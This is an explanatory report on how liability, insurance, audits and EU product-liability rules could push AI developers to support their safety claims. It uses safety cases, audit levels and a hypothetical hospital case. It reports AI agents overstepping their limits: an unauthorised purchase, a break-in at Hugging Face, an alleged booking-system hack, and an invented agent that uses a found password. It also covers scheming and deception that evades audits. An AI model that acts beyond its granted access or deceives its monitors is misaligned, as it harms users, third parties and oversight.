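# Liability and insurance rules that make AI developers prove their safety claims

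## What are safety claims, and why would liability make developers support them?

Companies that train large AI models publicly make safety claims, which are statements that a system will not cause a given kind of harm or that the risk is acceptably low. For example, a company may claim that its model gives no useful help to people who want to build a weapon, or that its agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as ordering goods or editing files) will ask before it spends money. The developer is the company that trains or controls the model, and the deployer is the business that puts the model to use, such as a bank that uses it for customer service.

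Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a safety claim. Rules on compensation, guarantees and insurance can change that by making a developer's costs depend on whether it can produce the evidence.

### Where developers make their claims

Most safety claims appear in system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. A system card is published with a new model and describes its behaviour, its known dangers and the tests that supported its release. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report gives the developer's own judgement of how much danger its models pose. A safety case is more demanding than any of these because it must argue step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

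A developer can sincerely make a safety claim that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI gave its experimental agent Operator safeguards meant to stop it from taking irreversible steps, including purchases, without the user's permission. In February 2025, Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, as Haykel recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025).

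### Why outsiders can seldom check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how third parties were assessing the leading developers at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. They could send the model questions and read its answers, but could not see its internals or the company's files. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, and often left out the method. When a developer gave testers more access, it usually did so under a confidential contract, and it had a large say in what they examined and what they could publish. Readers of a system card therefore have little way of telling whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

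Safety frameworks also have gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 set of ratings, gave NVIDIA's framework 43% for the transparency of its evaluation results. NVIDIA had committed to sharing data from its risk evaluations, though not specifically the results, and to warning other developers, but not governments, of severe hazards. Business customers could use a developer's safety case for the underlying model to argue that their own product is safe, but developers do not currently make such documents available, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

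There are reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Since October 2026, Anthropic has responded to this problem by letting in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. The team cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information.

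OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

The depth of access matters because a test of the finished model comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose well before the final version existed. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing seems sound.

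Developers grant all of this access voluntarily and choose who gets it. A person injured by an AI system does not get this access, so their main way to obtain the developer's files is to sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

### An invented case, and the legal terms it needs

Suppose a developer says that its agent will not act outside the accounts it is given, but the agent enters a hospital group's booking system and disables it for two days. The group loses $20 million, one patient suffers lasting injury, and 50,000 people have their medical records read.

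Something similar has allegedly happened on a very small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

The hospital group and the patient would probably sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm outside any contract. The usual standard is negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add to it. Ryan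 Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. If courts don't impose it, the hospital group would have to show that the developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and a party that fails to meet it loses the point. It normally lies with the person who sues, and it is hard to meet when the other side holds the logs and test results. A rebuttable presumption eases this difficulty by having the court take a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. Haykel suggests one for AI agents. If the victim shows that the injury came from an agent's departure from industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved that it had met the applicable standards or, where none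 exist, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. An affirmative defence is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given one to developers that passed an outside audit.

Under an insurance contract, an insurer takes a premium and pays for specified losses. The hospital group might be insured for its own lost income, and the developer for liability claims against it. If the group's insurer pays the $20 million, it can use subrogation, which lets an insurer or fund that has paid a victim pursue the responsible party in the victim's place. The developer would then face a professional opponent with money at stake and good reason to ask for the test records.

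### From the prospect of paying to the keeping of records

A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but it can take care, for example by testing thoroughly, without writing anything down. It has a legal reason to document its precautions only if the documents affect who pays or how much.

A rough calculation shows where the second reason comes from. Let *p* be the chance of an accident and *L* the damages. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the developer loses in court without safety records, and *q*₁ the chance that it loses with them. If the records cost *d* to make and keep, a developer that looks only at its legal bill will keep them when

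*d* < *pL*(*q*₀ − *q*₁)

Put the chance of the hospital accident at 1 in 100 and the damages at $20 million. If good records cut the chance of losing from 60% to 30%, they are worth $60,000 to the developer. Now suppose that they contain a tester's warning that nobody acted on, and raise the chance of losing to 80%. Their value is then minus $40,000, and the developer would save money by never having written them. (The formula leaves out one real benefit of testing, which is that it may uncover the fault and lower *p*.)

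*Operational Agency*, a 2026 paper on culpability in AI systems, cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments were used as evidence of hazards the manufacturers knew or could have known about. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of creating such evidence could discourage AI companies from investigating or recording risks at all. They don't count how often this happens, so the size of the problem is unknown.

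Their three remedies change different parts of the calculation. A legislature could require companies to investigate and document risks, which removes the choice. It could specify that doing so counts as evidence of reasonable care, which lowers *q*₁. Or it could impose strict liability for certain risks, so that evidence of the developer's care no longer affects the verdict. Under strict liability, the tester's warning doesn't hurt the company in court, so the company can look for faults without fearing what it will find. But it has little reason to show its tests to anyone else. Logs of what the agent did would still matter, because the victim must prove that this agent caused the harm.

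An outside audit is one way to make records count in the developer's favour. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could support a developer's case in court, and that a deployer could use them to show, before any accident, that it had followed recognised practice. Insurance can also give evidence a financial value, through the premium or the terms of a payout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

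Liability insurance, however, depends on the threat of lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company with no prospect of being held liable has no reason to insure against harm to others. Legally requiring it to buy a policy would not help much, they add, because the insurance would no longer track the risk.

### When the developer cannot pay

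This argument assumes that the defendant has enough money to pay the damages. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell observes that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

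In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident causes a loss *ℓ*. The efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *ℓ* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. He therefore takes too little care, and if his assets are low enough he takes none. He may also take up a dangerous activity that he would have avoided if he had to pay for the whole loss.

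A negligence rule reduces the problem. Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected loss, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, an injurer with only $30,000 saves $1,500 in expected liability by taking it, so he doesn't. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees him from liability altogether, which saves him $3,000, so he takes it.

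This result depends on the court seeing how much care he took. An AI developer without records cannot count on that, and a developer with few assets has less reason to keep records. In the hospital case, records worth $60,000 to a rich company would be worth only $6,000 to a developer with $2 million in assets. A large developer could presumably absorb a $20 million loss, but no company has enough assets to cover every possible accident. van der Merwe and colleagues note that damages give a company no financial reason to prevent harms that exceed its capitalisation.

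Insurance is the obvious remedy, but Shavell's model explains why injurers may not buy it voluntarily. If the injurer with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000 in harm, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. A legislature can make the cover compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that this tends to strengthen the motive to reduce risk when insurers can observe the level of care, and to weaken it when they cannot. AI insurers would face the same problem with system cards, because they cannot charge a developer less for a true safety claim if they have no way to check it.

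### A regulator that asks for the documents

Instead of relying on liability, a regulator can order developers to hand over their evidence. This duty applies before anyone is hurt and binds even a company too poor to pay damages, though enforcing it still takes penalties and inspections. A regulator also does not have to wait for a victim to sue, which matters because someone may never learn that a criminal used an AI system to help steal their bank login.

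Shavell (1984) argues in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and that liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. He concludes that using the two together is generally better. Both problems are severe for AI, because developers know far more about their systems than any agency does, and the harm from the worst accidents could exceed the developers' assets.

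Writers on AI disagree about whether regulation or liability should be the main tool. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Weil and Arnold put more weight on liability, because it lets companies choose their own precautions while best practices are still forming. They compare disclosure without liability to climate science without a carbon price, where everyone learns of the damage but the polluter's costs stay the same.

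The disagreement is largely about who can judge which evidence is worth having. A regulator can demand a test report, but needs considerable skill to know whether the test was any good. Under liability, the developer has to make that judgment by guessing what a court will find convincing. A wrong guess may go uncorrected for a long time, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment and the rest can take years.

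## What counts as adequate support for a safety claim?

Developers can get some idea of what a court will find convincing from other dangerous industries, which have had to justify their systems for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, regulators had mostly told companies which design rules to follow. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach because the rules did not push a company to examine the safety of its whole system.

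In a safety case, the developer has to justify the claim that the system is safe. Describing the testing process is not enough, because a reader can accept that the developer "tested the agent with the best available methods" and still think the agent is dangerous. The reader also assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

### The parts of a safety case

The document starts with the top claim, which the developer divides into sub-claims that are easier to check. The developer supports the sub-claims with evidence and gives an argument for why the evidence is enough. The assumptions of use are the conditions under which all of this holds.

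Here is a short case for the agent in the hospital example. The top claim is that, for six months after release, version 3 of the agent will not act outside the accounts its user has given it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach other computer systems only through a permission filter | Network logs from 5,000 test tasks, in which every connection passed through the filter |
| The filter refuses every request that falls outside the user's accounts | 10,000 forged requests, all of which the filter refused |
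| The agent cannot alter the filter or switch it off | A month of failed attempts by an outside security firm |

If the agent has to go through the filter and cannot tamper with it, and the filter passes only requests for the user's own accounts, then the agent stays inside those accounts. This argument holds only if the filter can tell whose account a request is really for. Safety engineers write such a condition down as a side-claim so that critics can see and attack it. The argument also depends on three assumptions of use: the customer runs the agent on the developer's servers, leaves the filter at its standard settings, and tells the developer before connecting new software.

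A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log from a trial customer in which the agent switched the filter off. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, if each test task lasted ten minutes but customers leave the agent running for days, the logs don't reflect the conditions in which customers use it. OpenAI ran into this problem with a model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use produced new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access.

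An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even though the evidence itself is true. Suppose a hospital employee once emailed a password to the agent's user. The agent finds it in the inbox, which it is allowed to read, and uses it to log in to the hospital's booking system through a web browser, which it is also allowed to use. The filter passes the request because it comes from an approved program. The filter did refuse all 10,000 forged requests, but none of them carried a genuine password.

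### How sure can a reader be?

The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues applies Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for judging safety cases. The developer first makes the positive case, in which every step follows logically and the evidence is strong enough to support the lowest-level claims. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the developer has to answer them. Any remaining doubts go on a list, and someone decides whether they are small enough to accept.

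Weighing a piece of evidence requires comparing how likely the claim looked before and after it, because a claim that looks likely afterwards may have looked just as likely before. One measure of what the evidence added is the rise in the claim's probability, *P*(*C*|*E*) − *P*(*C*), where *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence. If an expert thought the filter 90% likely to work before the test and 92% likely afterwards, the test raised that probability by two percentage points, however many forged requests it included.

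A related formula helps to choose the next test. If *E*₁ is the evidence already in hand and *E*₂ is a new result, then

*P*(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

A new test result adds most support to a safety claim when it would be likely if the claim were true but surprising given only the earlier evidence. Suppose an expert is 60% sure that a safety filter is sound after a first test, and that a sound filter would certainly pass the next one. If she gives the filter a 98% chance of passing another batch of similar requests, a pass raises her confidence only to 61%. If she gives it a 70% chance of withstanding skilled attackers, a pass raises her confidence to 86%. A court that judged the evidence by the number of test reports would therefore give too much weight to repeated tests that add little support.

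The hospital case has seven parts that must all be right: three steps from evidence to sub-claim, the side-claim, and three assumptions of use. If each is 95% certain and they are independent, confidence in the whole is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Barrett and colleagues ran this calculation in reverse for a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubt about each part. They think such levels would be very hard to reach where the parts depend on judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Separate arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are.

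In one set of interviews cited in the 2025 paper, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures and use them to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work is needed. An insurer should therefore not treat a 5% doubt about a safety case as a 5% chance of an accident.

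A developer can also easily gain confidence by replacing a claim that is hard to support, such as that an agent will never leave its accounts, with a weaker one, such as that the agent will not cause $1 billion of damage. The weaker claim would still be true if the hospital group lost its $20 million.

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that define how much assurance each level of risk requires. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent, so they decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. OpenAI has called for international standards that include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

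### What safety engineers criticise

Feakins and colleagues, whose backgrounds are in safety engineering and law, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Their main complaint is that most of the AI work treats a safety case as something to write once the model exists, to show that it does nothing terrible in tests. Aerospace engineers justify an engine mainly by the design decisions they made to prevent failures, and they treat testing as one step among many. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include what to leave out of the training data. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

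Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers define harm. One influential framework from 2024 covers catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a known fault becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. The framework's focus on catastrophes leaves a serious gap for liability law, since most people who sue will have suffered far smaller harms.

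A third criticism concerns missing arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. In a hypothetical example, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expanded this claim into sub-claims, including one that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. A test of the emergency protocol supported part of this sub-claim. Writing out the reasoning also let them identify an obvious doubt, that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure. A reader of the shorter version would have had no particular reason to consider this problem.

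### A published case that customers could not rely on

A safety case that satisfies its author may still be of little use to a customer. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported a 12-week exercise about RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The team tried to use it as part of RobotCorp's own safety case.

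Barrett and colleagues found that RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case. Its top claim covered use inside Google, where the company could make assumptions about its own oversight, but a customer gets the model without that oversight. DeepMind called the document an inability case, meaning that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues argue that it was really a control case, which depends on people and safeguards to stop the model.

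The team found other problems too. They took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean harm of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp could tolerate no more than $10 million. DeepMind had also used the same kind of stand-in test to support its claims about the model's stealth and situational awareness, so a flaw in the method could affect both claims.

One member of the team had led an earlier critical review of the DeepMind case, so the exercise was not fully independent. But the central point does not depend on anyone's judgement of the tests, because the case's top claim covered only Google. RobotCorp's team eventually wrote its own control case, and even that could support only a decision to spend more on safeguards and evidence.

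Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability cases will remain possible for the most capable models, and they list what developers should give customers instead:

- the conditions under which the claim holds, and what the customer must do to maintain them
- the known ways in which the model fails or could attack its surroundings, with an analysis of its reliability
- test results that tell a customer how capable an opponent its safeguards must withstand, for an identified version and configuration of the model

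Suppliers of industrial, automotive and railway components already provide documents of this kind. In the hospital example, the developer would have to tell customers that the filter checks which program sends a request but not whose password the request carries. A customer could then keep other people's passwords away from the agent. If the customer ignored the warning, a court would have a clearer basis for dividing the blame.

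### Who could judge such a document?

The people who might act on a safety case need different things from it. A judge would see it after an accident, when the question may be as narrow as whether the developer's tests of a filter justified releasing the model. The experts on each side would need the safety case as it stood on the day of release, the logs of the accident, and a working copy of the released model so they could repeat the tests. Developers replace their models often, so that copy may no longer exist unless someone was required to keep it.

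An insurer has to judge a safety claim before anything goes wrong. It needs the conditions of use, the list of unresolved doubts and prompt notice of changes, because even a new tool or a looser filter setting can alter the risk, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A regulator would want the full documents from several developers to compare them. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators and developers still have to build the capacity to review safety cases.

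An auditor could do much of the technical checking for all of these readers. The auditor would need the deepest access, including to unreleased model versions, internal records and staff. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow.

Someone at the company still has to understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI tools can now produce safety documents that look coherent although nobody at the company understands them. They propose that the person who approves a release should sign a statement of which parts of the case she can personally defend, which she takes on trust and why, and which she does not understand. They designed tests of this understanding, such as defending the case without AI help, but have not tried them out. A signed statement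 would at least give a court a dated record of what that person claimed to know.

### Four levels of audit

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know which kind of audit they are relying on. The costs and dates are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for levels 2 to 4 assume new investment.

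| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
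| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

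The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The gap between the two lowest levels still seems important for anyone weighing a safety case, because a level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while a level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests. METR's team at Anthropic has much of the access that level 2 requires, but it presumably falls short of level 3 because it cannot see the models' architecture.

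An audit may cost too much to be worthwhile for smaller claims. In the earlier calculation, good records were worth $60,000 to the developer in the hospital case. The cheapest audit costs at least five times that, so it would pay for itself in court only if it helped with at least five risks of that size. A developer with thousands of business customers could easily have that many, but a small company with one product might not.

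Even a thorough audit can mislead if it covers the wrong version of a model. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the main product is well controlled and never examine the riskier version that a partner is already using.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Some accidents happen before there is a finished product to audit, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those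 for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. The case must cover the training itself, the sealed environment where the model runs, and live monitoring. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a new fact, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected training.

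By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases come too late. But OpenAI set its own rules, and the people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to verify a model's safety case, and this would be a more independent check if OpenAI let them report their findings.

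### The objection that a safety case is advocacy

A developer writes a safety case to get a system approved and chooses which evidence to include. Critics in older industries have complained for years that the format creates false assurance, since an adequate case is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

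Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk from the start of development. That seems right as a description of good practice, but it answers Greenblatt only where developers begin early, because engineers who start writing after the model is finished already know which conclusion their employer wants.

Another reply is to assign someone to attack the safety case. In OpenAI's dissent report, this critic is a colleague, who knows the system well but has the same employer. The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues recommends critics from outside the company. Critics can use the questions from the August 2026 exercise: did the authors leave out awkward facts, did they gloss over the views of dissenting experts, and does the case hold together only because they drew the boundary of the system too narrowly? The last question would have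 exposed the fault in the hospital case, where the developer tested the filter but never considered the user's inbox.

Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already examined risk cases and rejected them. They also note that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

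There is little empirical evidence to settle the argument. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but few studies have tested this, and the nature of risk makes such studies difficult. The RobotCorp exercise produced a table of 18 doubts, so the method can help people find weaknesses, but an exercise with an invented company cannot show whether it prevents accidents.

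Courts expect each side to argue its own case, so they let each side see the other's documents. A failed test that the developer never mentions is harder to deal with, because an outsider cannot ask for a result without knowing it exists. A developer could solve much of this problem by giving its auditor a list of planned tests before running any of them. The auditor would then notice if a result was missing.

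## Who has to prove what when an AI system causes harm?

When a test result is missing in court, the party with the burden of proof usually loses the point, so a gap in the developer's records helps the developer unless it carries the burden. Legislators can leave the whole burden with the victim, require the developer to hand over its evidence, or tell the court to presume a fact until the developer disproves it. They can also make the developer pay for the harm its system causes, regardless of how careful the developer was.

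The two main claimants in the hospital example are the hospital group, which lost $20 million in business, and the patient, who suffered a lasting injury. European law now treats these losses very differently.

### Negligence: the victim proves the carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the group has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss. (Many courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such claims, but this example ignores that obstacle.) The group's own logs show that the agent signed in with a genuine password, but they cannot show whether the developer ever tested for that or whether an engineer had warned about it.

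Suppose the group wins 10% of such cases when the developer has no safety records, and 20% when it has thorough ones, because the group's lawyers may find a skipped test or a worried email in them. In the notation used earlier, the value of the records to the developer once the accident has happened is

*L*(*q*₀ − *q*₁) = $20 million × (0.10 − 0.20) = −$2 million

The developer's expected bill has risen from $2 million to $4 million because it wrote things down.

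These invented odds are worse for the victim than the 60% chance in the earlier calculation, and the result depends on them. If the group could win 40% of the time with its own logs and an expert witness, the same records would save the developer $4 million. Under a negligence rule, good records cost the developer money mainly when victims can prove little without them. That is probably common with AI, since the developer often runs the model on its own computers and holds the logs.

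### What the EU's new rules cover

Product liability depends on the product, not on whether the company was careless. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) quotes one justification from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales: strict liability "addresses the evidential difficulties faced by injured individuals".

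*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies this approach to software, including AI. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. That date comes from a correction of May 2026, and many law firms' guides still give "after 9 December".

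A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, the product's foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A public safety claim is probably part of how a company presents its product. If so, a developer that promises its agent will stay inside the user's accounts raises the standard the court will apply to that agent.

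This test doesn't suit AI well. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University points out that products with AI components show "behavior", whereas courts are used to examining a product's static condition. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but none for products. A court can inspect the wiring of a kettle that gave someone a shock, but an agent's software may be the same on the day it hacks into a hospital's systems as it was on the thousand days before, when it did nothing wrong.

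Under Article 6 of the EU directive, people can claim only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. They cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. The patient can therefore claim for losses such as medical costs and missed earnings, and for non-material harm such as pain where national law allows it. She can claim even though she never bought or used the agent.

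The hospital group cannot claim, because only individuals, not companies, have the right to compensation. The directive also does not cover pure economic loss, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains, and it largely excludes software that one business supplies to another. The 50,000 people whose medical records the agent read probably have no claim under these rules unless the intrusion made them ill, because reading a file does not destroy or corrupt it. They would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

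The largest loss in the example therefore stays under each country's ordinary rules on negligence and contract.

### Article 9: handing over the evidence

Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible and asks for disclosure, the court must require the developer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. To show plausibility, the patient could offer her medical notes, the hospital's log of the break-in and the developer's published claim about its agent. The developer can make a similar request if it shows that it needs her evidence to defend itself, for instance to check whether an older illness caused the injury.

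The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. To protect that information, a judge can, for example, restrict access to documents, limit who attends a hearing, or accept a redacted copy (Cutajar, 2026, *Defective By Design*). So a developer cannot refuse disclosure simply by calling its test methods confidential.

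The court may also order a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. A developer with a good safety case has already written most of what it would need. A developer that has 10,000 raw log files instead might have to write an explanation of them during the lawsuit, and the other side would check it for mistakes.

Many continental European legal systems have traditionally required litigants to exchange much less documentation than American and English systems do. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) also reports that lawyers increasingly use documents from American cases in foreign ones. A test report that a developer discloses in California could be used in a German court.

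How well the procedure works will depend on national judges. The law firm Jones Day notes that the directive does not define "plausibility", and that the Dutch draft law has raised doubts about whether existing safeguards protect confidential information well enough. If judges set a high threshold for plausibility, the patient would already need much of the developer's evidence to request its disclosure.

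A more basic limitation is that the developer has to disclose only evidence it already has. If it never tested its filter with somebody else's password, it can truthfully say that it has no such test. A disclosure rule by itself therefore gives developers no reason to look for bad results, although it does make those results harder to hide.

### Article 10: when the court presumes a defect

Article 10 puts the burden of proving defect, damage and causation on the claimant, but shifts parts of it to the developer in five situations.

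| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | How it might help the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | Strongly, if the developer withholds tests; much less, if it never ran them |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | Only if such a rule applied to the agent |
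| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective | Quite possibly, since the agent entered a stranger's computer system |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Doubtful, since physical injury is not the usual result of an agent leaving its accounts |
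| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Probably the best route if the developer kept few records |

A developer that withholds a failed test may lose on the issue the test concerned, because the court can presume against a party that fails to disclose evidence. Hiding the result therefore gains the developer little, unless the test is so damaging that disclosing it would certainly lose the case.

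The presumption for excessive difficulty matters more when the developer never ran the test. The claimant must show that technical or scientific complexity, or a comparable obstacle, makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient might argue that the developer kept no logs of the agent's reasoning, so nobody can reconstruct why it used the password. The article gives complexity as the main example of a difficulty but not the only one, so a court could accept that argument.

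"Likely" must mean a lower standard of proof than the court would otherwise apply, because the presumption would add nothing if "likely" meant the same as "proved". The presumption would help only a little in a court that normally accepts a fact if it is more likely than not, and more in one that normally requires near certainty.

National drafts differ on how easily a claimant should get this help. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty she must show, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Sweden's draft requires her to seek the evidence first, while in Finland an earlier request would strengthen her case but isn't required. Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, and warns that makers of complex products will have to prove their products safe without the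 claimant first proving a defect. That slightly overstates the effect of the difficulty presumption, because the claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. For a developer with no records, though, the practical difference may be small.

### Rebutting a presumption

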